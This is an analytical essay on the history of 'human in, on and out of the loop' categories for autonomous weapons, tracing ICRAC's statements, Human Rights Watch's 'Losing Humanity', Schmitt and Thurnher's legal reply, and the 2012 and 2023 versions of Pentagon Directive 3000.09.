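In September 2009, Sharkey, Asaro, Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann met in Sheffield and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC. Their founding *Mission Statement* (2009) calls for an international discussion about arms control for military robots, including a possible ban on armed autonomous unmanned systems, on the grounds that machines should not make the decision to kill people. It also proposes limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and bans on robot space weapons and on nuclear-armed unmanned systems. The founders did not think that having a human in the loop made a weapon acceptable, and they thought remotely controlled weapons could also make war more likely.

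A year later they held a larger workshop in Berlin, where a majority of the participants voted for a longer statement. The vote probably took place in September 2010, although ICRAC dates it to October. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, which funds German peace research, lists the workshop for 20–22 September in *Arms Control for Robots*, and the robot ethics blog Moral Machines published an extract from the statement on 25 September in *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010). Twenty-one people endorsed the statement by name, including Krishnan. Some participants disagreed with its details or its politics, and others could not sign because of their employers.

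The signatories declared it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force. They applied this to lethal, injurious or incapacitating force against a person, and to starting combat between military units or starting a war. In every case, they said, at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable. The statement does not mention the loop, and divides weapons only into "tele-operated" and "autonomous" ones. It seems to rule out a weapon that fires by itself while a person watches, because the machine determines the use of force, but the signatories did not discuss this case.

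The signatories allowed for exceptions. Negotiators might exempt automation that had long been customary in weapons and security systems, or that was necessary to protect human life from immediate threats. A system like the Phalanx could probably qualify on both grounds. But the signatories rejected the claim that robots need autonomy to defend themselves, which would rule out Singer's robot that shoots back unless people were also in danger. The line is reasonable, but soldiers often work next to their robots, so a shot at a robot is likely to endanger them too.

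ICRAC also had a political reason for such a simple principle. The member who presented the first draft in Berlin later argued in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the core of a treaty, because almost everyone who considered the alternative found it abhorrent. A campaign could use this reaction against opponents who called robotic weapons inevitable or militarily necessary. A slogan about deciding to kill is easier to support than one about supervisory control, but negotiators would still have to work out what counts as a decision.

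Alston's report, dated 23 August 2010, was more moderate. He complained that human rights organisations had almost entirely ignored the subject because it seemed exotic, the information was technical and other abuses were more urgent. He asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives, lawyers, philosophers and engineers. The group would consider requiring unmanned weapons to be at least as safe as comparable crewed ones, testing them before deployment, and fitting them with recorders so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. He did not propose a ban, and the national moratoria that Heyns called for in 2013 went much further.

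Anderson and Waxman opposed a ban. Their essay appeared in *Policy Review* in December 2012, just after *Losing Humanity*. Wittes (2012), in *Readings*, mentions having linked to the essay while criticising the Human Rights Watch report. But their draft dates from April, so they did not write it as a reply. They accepted most of the evidence about speed and jamming and agreed that the human role would slowly diminish, but they saw this as a reason to expect a prohibition to fail. They also thought a ban was ethically questionable because some of the new systems would be precise enough to spare civilians.

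Instead they wanted norms to develop step by step along with the weapons. The United States would have to be less secretive and explain what it considered acceptable, before people who wanted either a ban or hardly any limits set international expectations. They imagined another country selling a robot that attacks anyone who fires a weapon, without regard for civilians nearby. The United States would consider such a robot illegal but would still have to face it in battle. This is a good reason not to rely on American restraint alone, but it does not clearly favour norms over a treaty, since a seller who ignores a treaty would presumably ignore American norms too.

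The people in this debate knew each other's work but did not share a vocabulary for the human role. Anderson and Waxman thanked Arkin and Sharkey for their help, and Canning and Dabringer's *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* included contributions from Singer, Sparrow, Asaro, Altmann and Arkin.

### The earliest use of three positions

| Text | Date | Loop wording | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
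| Singer, essay | January 2009 | In, out | Two |
| ICRAC, founding declaration | September 2009 | "Man in the loop", against "autonomous" | Two, one with a loop label |
| Alston | August 2010 | In, on, out | Three phrases, but no scheme |
| ICRAC, Berlin statement | September 2010 | None | Two, "tele-operated" and "autonomous" |
| *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* | 2010 | In, on, "full autonomy" | Three stages |
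| Anderson and Waxman, draft | April 2012 | In, out; "on" in a quotation | Three steps, without the labels |
| Human Rights Watch | November 2012 | In, on, out | Three categories |

Alston's report is the earliest text covered here that contains all three phrases. He used "man in the loop" for current drones and took "on the loop" from the Flight Plan. He also wrote that some countries were developing systems that could take humans "out of the lethal decision-making loop". The phrases are spread over several paragraphs, and he did not present them as a set.

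The earliest three-part sequence is in Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2010, issue 4). According to its abstract, most US military roadmaps since 2004 had included a plan to automate killing in three stages, first with a person in the loop, then with a person on the loop, and finally with fully autonomous machines. The Air Force's Flight Plan had treated supervision and autonomous combat decisions as simultaneous developments, whereas Sharkey presented supervision as the stage before full autonomy. This made it natural to see a human on the loop as someone who would later be removed.

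Sharkey calls his last stage "full autonomy", but others used the phrase "out of the loop". It appears in the title of a 2005 US Joint Forces Command report that Singer cited, and in the titles of two works listed by Marra and McNeil (2013), a 2011 article by Markus Wagner and a paper by Shane Harris. All three are about removing people from the loop, but a title alone does not show that the author had a three-part scheme.

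The earliest of these texts to sort weapons into in, on and out of the loop is therefore *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November 2012. It says that robotic weapons "are often divided into three categories", which suggests that it was not claiming the scheme as its own. An earlier version may well exist, perhaps in a military briefing or a conference paper, but the best-known writings of the previous four years contain only the separate elements of the scheme, not the three categories together.

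## Human Rights Watch's three categories in "Losing Humanity"

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic set out the three categories in the summary of *Losing Humanity*, before discussing the law or any particular weapon. The categories cover "robotic weapons", which Human Rights Watch describes as unmanned, and depend on how much a person is involved in what the weapon does, whether it shoots at missiles or at people. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command", an on-the-loop weapon can do both "under the oversight of a human operator" who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction".

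The definitions describe what a weapon *can* do, so they are hard to apply to weapons with more than one mode. A gun might need a person's permission to fire in one mode and fire by itself in another, and Human Rights Watch did not say which mode decides its category. Somebody also has to program every weapon and switch it on, so "without any human input" presumably refers to input after that point.

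Human Rights Watch gave no source for its statement that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way, which is unusual in a report with more than 180 notes. The nearest notes cover the definition of a robot, how good an override has to be, and other names for fully autonomous weapons. The most likely source is Noel Sharkey, who had described a similar sequence of three stages in 2010. Human Rights Watch interviewed him in September 2012 and thanked him for a technical review of the report, but did not credit him with the categories. Other writers soon treated them as the organisation's own. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, wrote in an early reply to the report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), that Human Rights Watch "distinguishes three categories of systems".

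### Where the proposed ban begins

Human Rights Watch proposed a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", a term that covers every out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon with so little supervision that it is in effect out of the loop. The ban therefore excludes on-the-loop weapons with effective supervision, as well as all in-the-loop weapons.

This step matters more than the definitions because without it, a government could escape the ban by putting a person in front of a screen with a button to press. Human Rights Watch gave two examples of inadequate supervision: an operator with no time to override the computer's decision to fire, and a single operator overseeing a swarm of dozens of aircraft.

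But "Losing Humanity" set no minimum time and no maximum number of aircraft, and said that deciding where to draw the line would require further study. An inspector could not find the answer by examining the weapon, because a swarm might be acceptable with twenty operators but not with one, and an armed force can change its staffing overnight.

Human Rights Watch cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported autonomous weapons and soon became one of the report's main critics, for the idea that an override must be meaningful. He had written that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". Strictly speaking, an operator who must approve each engagement is in the loop, so Thurnher's warning applies equally to a command the operator gives without thinking. The report's definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not cover that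 case. The recommendation at the end of the report is wider and covers any weapon with so little human involvement in targeting that people are effectively out of the loop.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition based its campaign on the term "fully autonomous weapon" and wanted a treaty against developing, producing, selling or using any such weapon. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, calls *Losing Humanity* the coalition's "manifesto".

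### Defences against missiles and rockets

Much of the evidence for nominal supervision comes from systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The oldest is the Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. It detects approaching missiles or aircraft and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at them. According to the Navy, it can autonomously search for, evaluate, track and engage targets, and check whether it has destroyed them. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, reported that it had built 890 and that 25 countries' navies used them.

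C-RAM is a land-based version of the Phalanx. The US sent it to bases in Iraq in 2005, and 22 systems there reportedly made more than 100 interceptions. An Army publication stated that a human operator certifies each target after C-RAM detects it, which would put a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the operator would have to do this almost instantly.

Israel's Iron Dome uses radar to identify short-range rockets and artillery shells up to 70 kilometres away. In a split second it recommends a response to an operator, who must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire.

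Germany designed the Mantis to protect its bases in Afghanistan. It can open fire with six automatic guns within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and the operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could also stop it. If the operator could not, the Mantis would meet the definition of an out-of-the-loop weapon, although Human Rights Watch believed no fully autonomous weapon existed yet.

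Peter W. Singer wrote in *Scientific American* in 2010 that people took part in C-RAM's decisions mainly when they programmed it. During an attack the operator can only veto the system's decision and has half a second to do so, and few operators will challenge what they regard as the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch connected this reluctance with "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is unreliable or wrong, and took the definition from an article by Peter Asaro.

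Lack of time and excess of trust are separate problems. Training might make operators more sceptical, but they would still have no more than half a second to decide, and a slower rocket would give them longer to think without making them more sceptical. Human Rights Watch took the half-second figure from a magazine article and did not cite a test or an incident in which an operator had tried to use the veto and failed, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

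### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Human Rights Watch presented these systems as a step towards autonomy but distinguished them from the weapons it wanted to ban. It wrote that they are "technically" not fully autonomous and that "automatic" is a better description.

This is hard to reconcile with the definitions. If Singer was right about C-RAM, its supervisor can hardly supervise it, so this on-the-loop weapon fits what Human Rights Watch meant by a fully autonomous weapon. The Phalanx probably does too. Banning both would have deprived many navies of a defence they relied on, and the campaign would have begun with a dispute over weapons that mostly shoot at missiles.

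Human Rights Watch took the distinction between automatic and autonomous robots from Sharkey. He defined an automatic robot as one that carries out a programmed sequence of operations or moves in a structured environment, like a robot arm that paints cars. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and uses its sensors to adjust its movements. Armin Krishnan, in his book on killer robots, likewise described the Phalanx as having only "pre-programmed autonomy", with little capacity to depart from its instructions.

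The Phalanx, though, is quite unlike a robot that paints cars, because a missile can come from any direction and the gun must find and track it with its own sensors. That fits Sharkey's description of an autonomous machine fairly well. The best case for calling the Phalanx automatic is that it looks for only a few kinds of fast-moving object and follows simple decision rules. The difference between automatic and autonomous is then one of degree, and Human Rights Watch did not say how complicated the rules or surroundings must become before a weapon counts as autonomous.

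It also gave more practical reasons for treating the defensive systems separately: they stay in one place, they are used for defence, and they destroy munitions. These are good reasons to worry less about a missile defence than about a robot that targets people, but they are unrelated to how closely a human supervises either weapon. Human Rights Watch could have included the type of target in its definition of a fully autonomous weapon, much as the Berlin signatories had applied part of their principle to force against a person.

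Critics of the report defined the relationship between automatic and autonomous systems differently. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) treated automatic defences as a kind of autonomous system, distinguished by being fixed and solely defensive. They did not mention Sharkey's test of how structured the surroundings are.

Human Rights Watch wanted further study of the defensive systems rather than declaring them acceptable, partly because even a successful interception can scatter shrapnel over a populated area.

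### Sentries and attack drones

Human Rights Watch was more worried about machines that could attack people. In 2010, South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots, which cost $200,000 each, for testing along its border with North Korea. They use heat and motion sensors to detect people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, and alert a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the person through the robot and decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher.

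As deployed, the SGR-1 needed a human command to fire, but the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* had reported in 2007 that it also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without one. Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government had originally made similar statements, then changed its position and removed them from its websites. If the mode existed, switching to it would have changed the robot's category.

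Israel used a similar remote-controlled gun, Sentry Tech, along its border with Gaza. An Israeli commander said that soldiers would have to "keep the man in the loop" at least in the initial phases of deployment. Human Rights Watch reasonably took this as a hint that the requirement might change.

The Israeli Harpy fits the argument less well. According to Human Rights Watch, it flies to its patrol area autonomously, looks for hostile radar signals and destroys a target with an explosive warhead. Human Rights Watch nevertheless included it among weapons that are not yet fully autonomous, on the grounds that humans still control the decision to use lethal force. It did not explain what a human decides after launch. Sharkey had told the organisation that the Harpy could not distinguish an air-defence radar from one that an enemy had placed on a school, a criticism that would make little sense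 if a person checked its targets.

The table compares the human role that Human Rights Watch described for each weapon with the category that follows from its definitions.

| Weapon | Human role described | Category under the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | At most, accepts or overrides the computer's plan within seconds | In, on or out of the loop, depending on the setting |
| C-RAM | Certifies the target, or has a half-second veto | In or on the loop |
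| Iron Dome | Gives the command to fire | In the loop |
| Mantis | Monitors, perhaps without an override | On or out of the loop |
| SGR-1 | Gives the command to fire, except in the reported automatic mode | In the loop, or on or out of it in automatic mode |
| Sentry Tech | Evaluates the data and decides whether to fire | In the loop |
| Harpy | None mentioned during the attack | Out of the loop |

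Iron Dome has a human in the loop because its operator gives a command, but that person may have no more time to think than the C-RAM operator, who has a veto. The categories are based on what the operator is formally required to do, whereas Human Rights Watch was mainly concerned with whether the operator has a chance to do it properly.

### The Flight Plan quotation

Human Rights Watch quoted two sentences from page 41 of the US Air Force's Flight Plan to show that armed forces wanted machines to have more autonomy. One was the forecast that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and the other was about machines making combat decisions. Human Rights Watch left out the condition that came next, that leaders must first resolve the legal and ethical questions. Schmitt and Thurnher included it when they quoted the same passage.

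The omission makes the Air Force look more decided than it was, although the missing condition only required somebody to make the decision before machines took over and did not promise to keep humans in control. In the next paragraph, Human Rights Watch reported that many military documents promised continued human supervision of lethal force. It quoted such statements from the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence and called them "laudable", but warned that policy could change.

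*Losing Humanity* also changed the meaning of "on the loop" when it quoted the Flight Plan. The Air Force planners had used the phrase for supervising aircraft and monitoring "certain decisions", many of which have nothing to do with weapons. The report defines it as overseeing a robot that selects targets and delivers force, then quotes the Flight Plan a few pages later. Readers who go through the report in order will think the Air Force was predicting that most of its weapons would soon attack by themselves while people watched.

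Other documents in the same passage were better evidence of an interest in autonomous attack. The US Navy's 2004 plan for unmanned undersea vehicles described ones that could "sense, track, identify, target, and destroy an enemy—all autonomously". The Navy admitted that this was futuristic, but it was clearly talking about weapons.

Human Rights Watch did not keep strictly to its own definition. It wrote that humans "remain on the loop" for the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft that could take off, fly a programmed mission and return in response to mouse clicks. The prototype carried no weapons, so there was no use of force to oversee. Northrop Grumman, which built it, was describing an operator who monitors the flight instead of flying the aircraft by remote control, which is what the Air Force had meant by supervisory control.

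"Losing Humanity" also applied its categories to SWARMS, a project in which one person directs a group of small aircraft. In tests in August 2012, a single operator did this with a laptop and a military radio. The designers had originally meant the aircraft to gather intelligence, but Human Rights Watch described the operator as a human on the loop and warned that the swarm could become a "de facto out-of-the-loop weapon". That warning would be fair for an armed swarm, but the tests showed only that one person could direct several aircraft. They did not show whether that person could stop a wrongful attack.

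### The legal case

Human Rights Watch used these categories in an argument about international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. "Losing Humanity" argued that fully autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of distinction, because telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on understanding a person's intentions. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would probably understand what was happening, but a machine might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch also thought that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human judgement, and that a sentry robot might shoot a wounded man again because it could not tell that he was no longer a threat. It invoked the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people in cases no treaty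 covers by appealing to humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". It cited a survey that Ronald Arkin, a supporter of autonomous weapons, had helped conduct, in which more than half of the participants considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. Human Rights Watch also saw no fair way to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. A commander might be unable to foresee it, a programmer would not have intended it, poor victims of a war could hardly sue a foreign manufacturer, and a robot would not care about being punished.

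### Schmitt and Thurnher's objections

Schmitt expanded his reply into a longer article with Thurnher, by then his colleague at the Naval War College. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the *Harvard National Security Journal* published the article in May 2013.

Schmitt and Thurnher stated that Human Rights Watch had not suggested banning weapons with less than full autonomy, and gave Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome as examples of supervised systems. That statement overlooks the widened meaning of "fully autonomous weapon". They also wrote that supervised systems differ from fully autonomous ones only in that a person with an override "carefully monitors" the supervised systems. Human Rights Watch intended its evidence about vetoes and automation bias to show that the monitoring might not be careful, and Schmitt and Thurnher did not address that evidence at that point.

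Schmitt and Thurnher's main legal objection was that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even if they kill only soldiers, while a rifle is lawful even though a soldier commits a crime by shooting a civilian with it. They argued that a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians could still be lawful if there were places to use it without endangering civilians. Their examples were attacks on tanks in remote desert and on warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. The weapon would have to stay within a set area and arguably within a time limit, because few places are always empty of civilians.

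They are right that the degree of human involvement does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Human Rights Watch had concentrated on wars fought among civilians, where its argument is much stronger. But the desert example does not settle whether governments should agree on a new ban. Many governments banned antipersonnel mines even though armies can also lay them where there are no civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher also explained how a machine might comply with the rule of proportionality. Armed forces already estimate civilian casualties from factors such as a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. A computer could do this calculation, but it would have more difficulty judging the military advantage, which depends on the situation. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops, for example, is worth more than destroying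 one far from the front.

Schmitt and Thurnher conceded that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage any time soon. They proposed that a person set a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance. In intense fighting, for example, the weapon might attack a tank if the attack was expected to kill no more than one civilian. A commander who considered even one death excessive in the circumstances would not use the weapon, or would lower the limit if the weapon allowed it. Later systems might adjust the limit themselves, say for a concentration of tanks.

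They therefore concluded that "humans are never really 'out of the loop'". People program the weapon, choose its limits and decide where and when to launch it, so they still make the judgement the law requires, but earlier. Singer had made almost the same observation about C-RAM's programming, but he saw it as a sign of how little the operator decides.

The disagreement is about whether a judgement on tanks in general can count as a judgement on a particular tank several hours later. By then, a bus full of refugees might have stopped beside it. A weapon with good enough sensors could detect the bus and hold its fire, but nobody would have considered that particular attack. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves pointed out that the more time has passed since anyone last programmed the weapon, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally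 is to use it. Their version of the loop therefore also depends on time, and like Human Rights Watch, they did not say how much time is acceptable.

Schmitt and Thurnher thought Human Rights Watch expected too much of human beings. They pointed to American fighter pilots who, in 1994, flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. They also blamed human error for the Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, because the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack. Singer had used the same case as an example of too much trust in a computer. Both explanations could be right, since a display can show an aircraft's altitude correctly and still mislead the crew about what kind of aircraft it is.

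Human Rights Watch accepted that fear and anger lead soldiers to kill civilians, but argued that compassion also restrains them. It added that a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own people, while robots would not refuse. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that emotions had contributed to atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. Neither side could measure whether emotions prevent more killings than they cause.

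Scholars were still arguing about this comparison in 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), critics of autonomous weapons respond to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends the weapons' potential. They maintain that their case does not depend on humans being good, because the laws of war were made with human capacities and limitations in mind, and a machine may be unable to follow them even if people often break them. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller replies to the charge that he was too optimistic about the technology.

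The two sides disagreed less about responsibility than they seemed to. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that a commander who sends a weapon unable to recognise civilians into an area full of them commits a war crime. Human Rights Watch had already accepted that a commander who recklessly deploys such a weapon would be responsible. It was concerned about a weapon that passes its tests, is sent on a lawful mission and kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw. Schmitt and Thurnher's examples do not address that case, because they all involve somebody who knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

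They also argued that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The law already requires an attacker to choose, among available weapons that offer the same military advantage, the one that will do the least harm to civilians. If an autonomous weapon had better sensors than any crewed aircraft, a ban would leave the commander with the less accurate option. That danger would be real if such a weapon were ever built, but in 2013 it was as speculative as the harm that Human Rights Watch predicted.

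Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". But they wrote in a footnote that South Korea had begun developing fully autonomous armed ground systems for its border. The only modern ban they knew of on a weapon that nobody had yet fielded was the 1995 prohibition on permanently blinding lasers. They thought governments had accepted it because lasers that blind temporarily could usually do the same job. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wanted to act early because governments become more reluctant to give up a weapon once they have paid to develop it.

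## The three weapon classes in the Pentagon's 2012 directive

Directive 3000.09 mainly sets out who must approve a weapon before the US military can develop and use it. The Department of Defense sorted weapons into classes for this purpose and did not ban any class. The approval process depends on who selects the weapon's targets, what the weapon attacks and what it protects.

### Two classes and a subset

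The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operators can step in and end an engagement.

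The three names cover only two separate classes, because supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without needing a sailor to act is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and ready to switch it off. The department had no separate name for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

The directive classes a weapon as human-supervised only if its operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if it malfunctions. A gun with an off switch would fail this test if it could hit a dozen friendly aircraft before anyone reached the switch, and it would lose the easier approval that some supervised weapons get. The directive does not define unacceptable damage separately, but its entry on unintended engagements mentions collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow,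 which is probably the best guide.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so some weapons could meet both definitions. For example, a missile might be able to find and hit a ship that nobody chose, even though its crew intends it to hit only the ship they chose.

### Missiles that find their own targets

A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, so the crew can turn to something else. If the missile's sensor, called a seeker, locked on to a particular tank before launch, the crew has plainly selected that tank. A missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. When a warship fires one at an enemy vessel beyond the horizon, the missile flies to where the vessel should be, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. Nobody intervenes after launch, so the missile looks much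 like an autonomous weapon.

The department listed both kinds of missile as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the target and the missile only has to find it. The condition was that users rely on "tactics, techniques, and procedures", the military's term for its working methods, to maximise the probability that only selected targets are in the "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on. The basket is the area where the seeker can pick up a target. In this example, the crew might need a recent position for the enemy vessel, check for other ships nearby and keep the seeker off until the missile is close.

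Inspecting the missile would not show whether the crew had met this condition. The same missile could qualify as semi-autonomous on the open ocean but not in a crowded strait. The condition also sets no minimum probability of finding the right ship, so a crew that did its best with a two-hour-old position could arguably satisfy it even if the chance was poor.

The department left another gap in 2012 by not defining "specific target group." An officer who sends a missile against one column of tanks has chosen a group. An officer who programs a missile to attack any tank of a certain model might claim to have done the same, although the missile would select among tanks the officer did not know about. This second missile would be semi-autonomous under a broad reading of the phrase and autonomous under a narrow one.

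### What the directive covers

The directive covers crewed and unmanned platforms, lethal and non-lethal weapons, and "non-kinetic" force such as electronic jamming as well as bullets and explosives. It also covers guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate between targets. The department left out:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations
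- unarmed, unmanned platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance

Most of these exclusions are unsurprising. An unguided bomb doesn't select targets, and a person steers a wire-guided missile all the way to its target. The exclusion of mines is less obvious. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, without any human decision at that moment, so many mines would otherwise arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes computer programs that attack networks by themselves, however much damage they do.

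Some design and testing rules apply to all three classes. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must finish an attack within the time its commander and operator intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask for further human input. Its controls must be understandable to a trained operator, show the state of the system and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour in realistic conditions and test the software again after any change.

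### Ordinary approval and senior review

If a weapon's intended use is on a short list, it needs only the department's standard weapons approval. The list has one entry each for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons and autonomous weapons of any kind.

The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force against any kind of target, including a person whom an operator has selected. If the weapon is on an unmanned platform, it must be designed so that, when the communications link is weak or lost, it does not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator has not already selected.

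This rule deals with the jamming problem that Singer and others had raised. An armed drone that loses contact may not look for a new target, but it may finish an attack its operator has already ordered, since the department did not require it to break off. Because the rule does not keep the operator informed, the drone might continue an attack that the operator would have cancelled after seeing a school bus arrive.

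Supervised autonomous weapons may select and engage targets in local defence, to intercept "time-critical" or "saturation" attacks. A time-critical attack arrives too fast for slower methods to stop, and a saturation attack consists of more incoming weapons than the defenders could otherwise handle. The weapon must also defend either an installation with people in it, from a fixed position, or the crewed platform that carries it, such as a ship. The Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description well.

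Within this exception, a supervised weapon may not select humans as targets. A gun at a base could shoot down mortar rounds automatically, but the exception would not cover using it automatically against soldiers storming the gate. The second use would only need senior review, and the directive does not forbid it or make it illegal. The department did not explain whether attacking a crewed aircraft counts as selecting the people inside. Presumably it does not, because otherwise the exception could hardly cover a ship's defences against aircraft.

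The last entry covers autonomous weapons, supervised or not, that use non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment. The department's example was "some forms of electronic attack". This could include a system that jams enemy radars by itself, but not a missile that homes in on a radar and blows it up, even though the glossary counts such missiles as electronic attack.

Any other use requires senior review, in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and acquisition must approve the weapon twice. Before formal development, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the military fields the weapon, they check the test results, whether training and doctrine for operators and commanders are adequate, and a full legal review. Because the first review relies largely on plans, a weapon that passes it can still fail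 the second years later.

Both stages depend on the heads of the military services and defence agencies, who must submit the weapon. The organisation that wants a weapon therefore makes the first judgement about whether it needs senior review. Commanders in the field also must not use or modify an approved weapon in a way that goes beyond the list.

### The 2017 change and the 2023 revision

In May 2017, the US Department of Defense amended the directive and described the changes as administrative. The classes, definitions and review rules stayed the same, but the department removed a clause under which the directive would have expired on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current. If the clause had remained, the directive might have lapsed two months before its replacement came out.

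Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the January 2023 revision was its first major update. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the revision to changes in the world and in the department, and to rules about reissuing directives periodically. In the Pentagon's news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That is fair for the two classes and the human judgment standard, but less so for the details of review.

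The department removed "human" before "operator" throughout the definitions, so "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised". The change is smaller than it looks. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new text still defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot fill the role.

In 2023 the US Department of Defense also defined a specific target group, which it had left undefined in 2012, as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target or a particular model of tank does not count. The missile in the earlier example, which attacks any tank of a certain model, is therefore autonomous under the 2023 definition. This definition is probably the most important change to the classes, because without it a developer could have avoided senior review by describing the target broadly enough.

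The 2023 directive also changed the definition of selecting a target, and this change is harder to interpret. The 2012 text treated selection as a decision to engage a target. The 2023 text treats it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to what recognition software does. The department probably did not intend a large change, since the new text still lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets, but the line between finding a target and selecting it is less clear.

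The department altered the review rules more than the definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon.
- A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can require a new review.
- Defences of crewed bases and platforms can be "networked", so the gun no longer has to be at the base or on the ship it protects.
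- Supervised weapons may defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels without senior review.
- The bar on selecting humans is gone, but the exceptions for supervised weapons now cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.

The fourth change is the largest relaxation. The exception for crewed bases and ships still applies only to time-critical or saturation attacks, but the new one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn said it was now easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. According to Breaking Defense, he was referring to self-defence against equipment, not personnel. A robot dog that shoots at enemy robots to protect itself might not need senior review, though one that autonomously shoots at people still would.

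The 2023 text also dropped the sentence about lost communications. A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would still need senior review unless its use fell under one of the exceptions. But readers now have to work this out from the definitions, whereas the 2012 text stated the rule in one sentence.

| Weapon and intended use | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
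| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Drone weapon that would select new targets if its link failed | Senior review | Senior review, unless an exception applies |
| Supervised, intercepting missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Ordinary approval if on board | Ordinary approval if on board or networked |
| Supervised, defending an uncrewed vessel against equipment | Senior review | Ordinary approval |
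| Supervised, selecting people as targets | Senior review | Senior review |
| Autonomous, jamming equipment without lethal or kinetic force | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Unsupervised, using lethal force | Senior review | Senior review |

The reviewers changed partly because the department had reorganised. The Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises Congress, listed the reviewers as the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and either the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment or the one for research and engineering. Since 2023, the research under secretary has taken part before development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding, and the vice chairman has replaced the chairman. A working group supports them and can advise the services on whether a weapon needs review. The department must also have a written record when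 developers decide that a weapon is exempt, which makes it harder to skip the review quietly.

The reviewers now have more to check than they did in 2012. A weapon must keep its attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time, and its design and planned use must account for the risk to anything that is not a target. Its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly. If it uses artificial intelligence, it must also comply with the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020.

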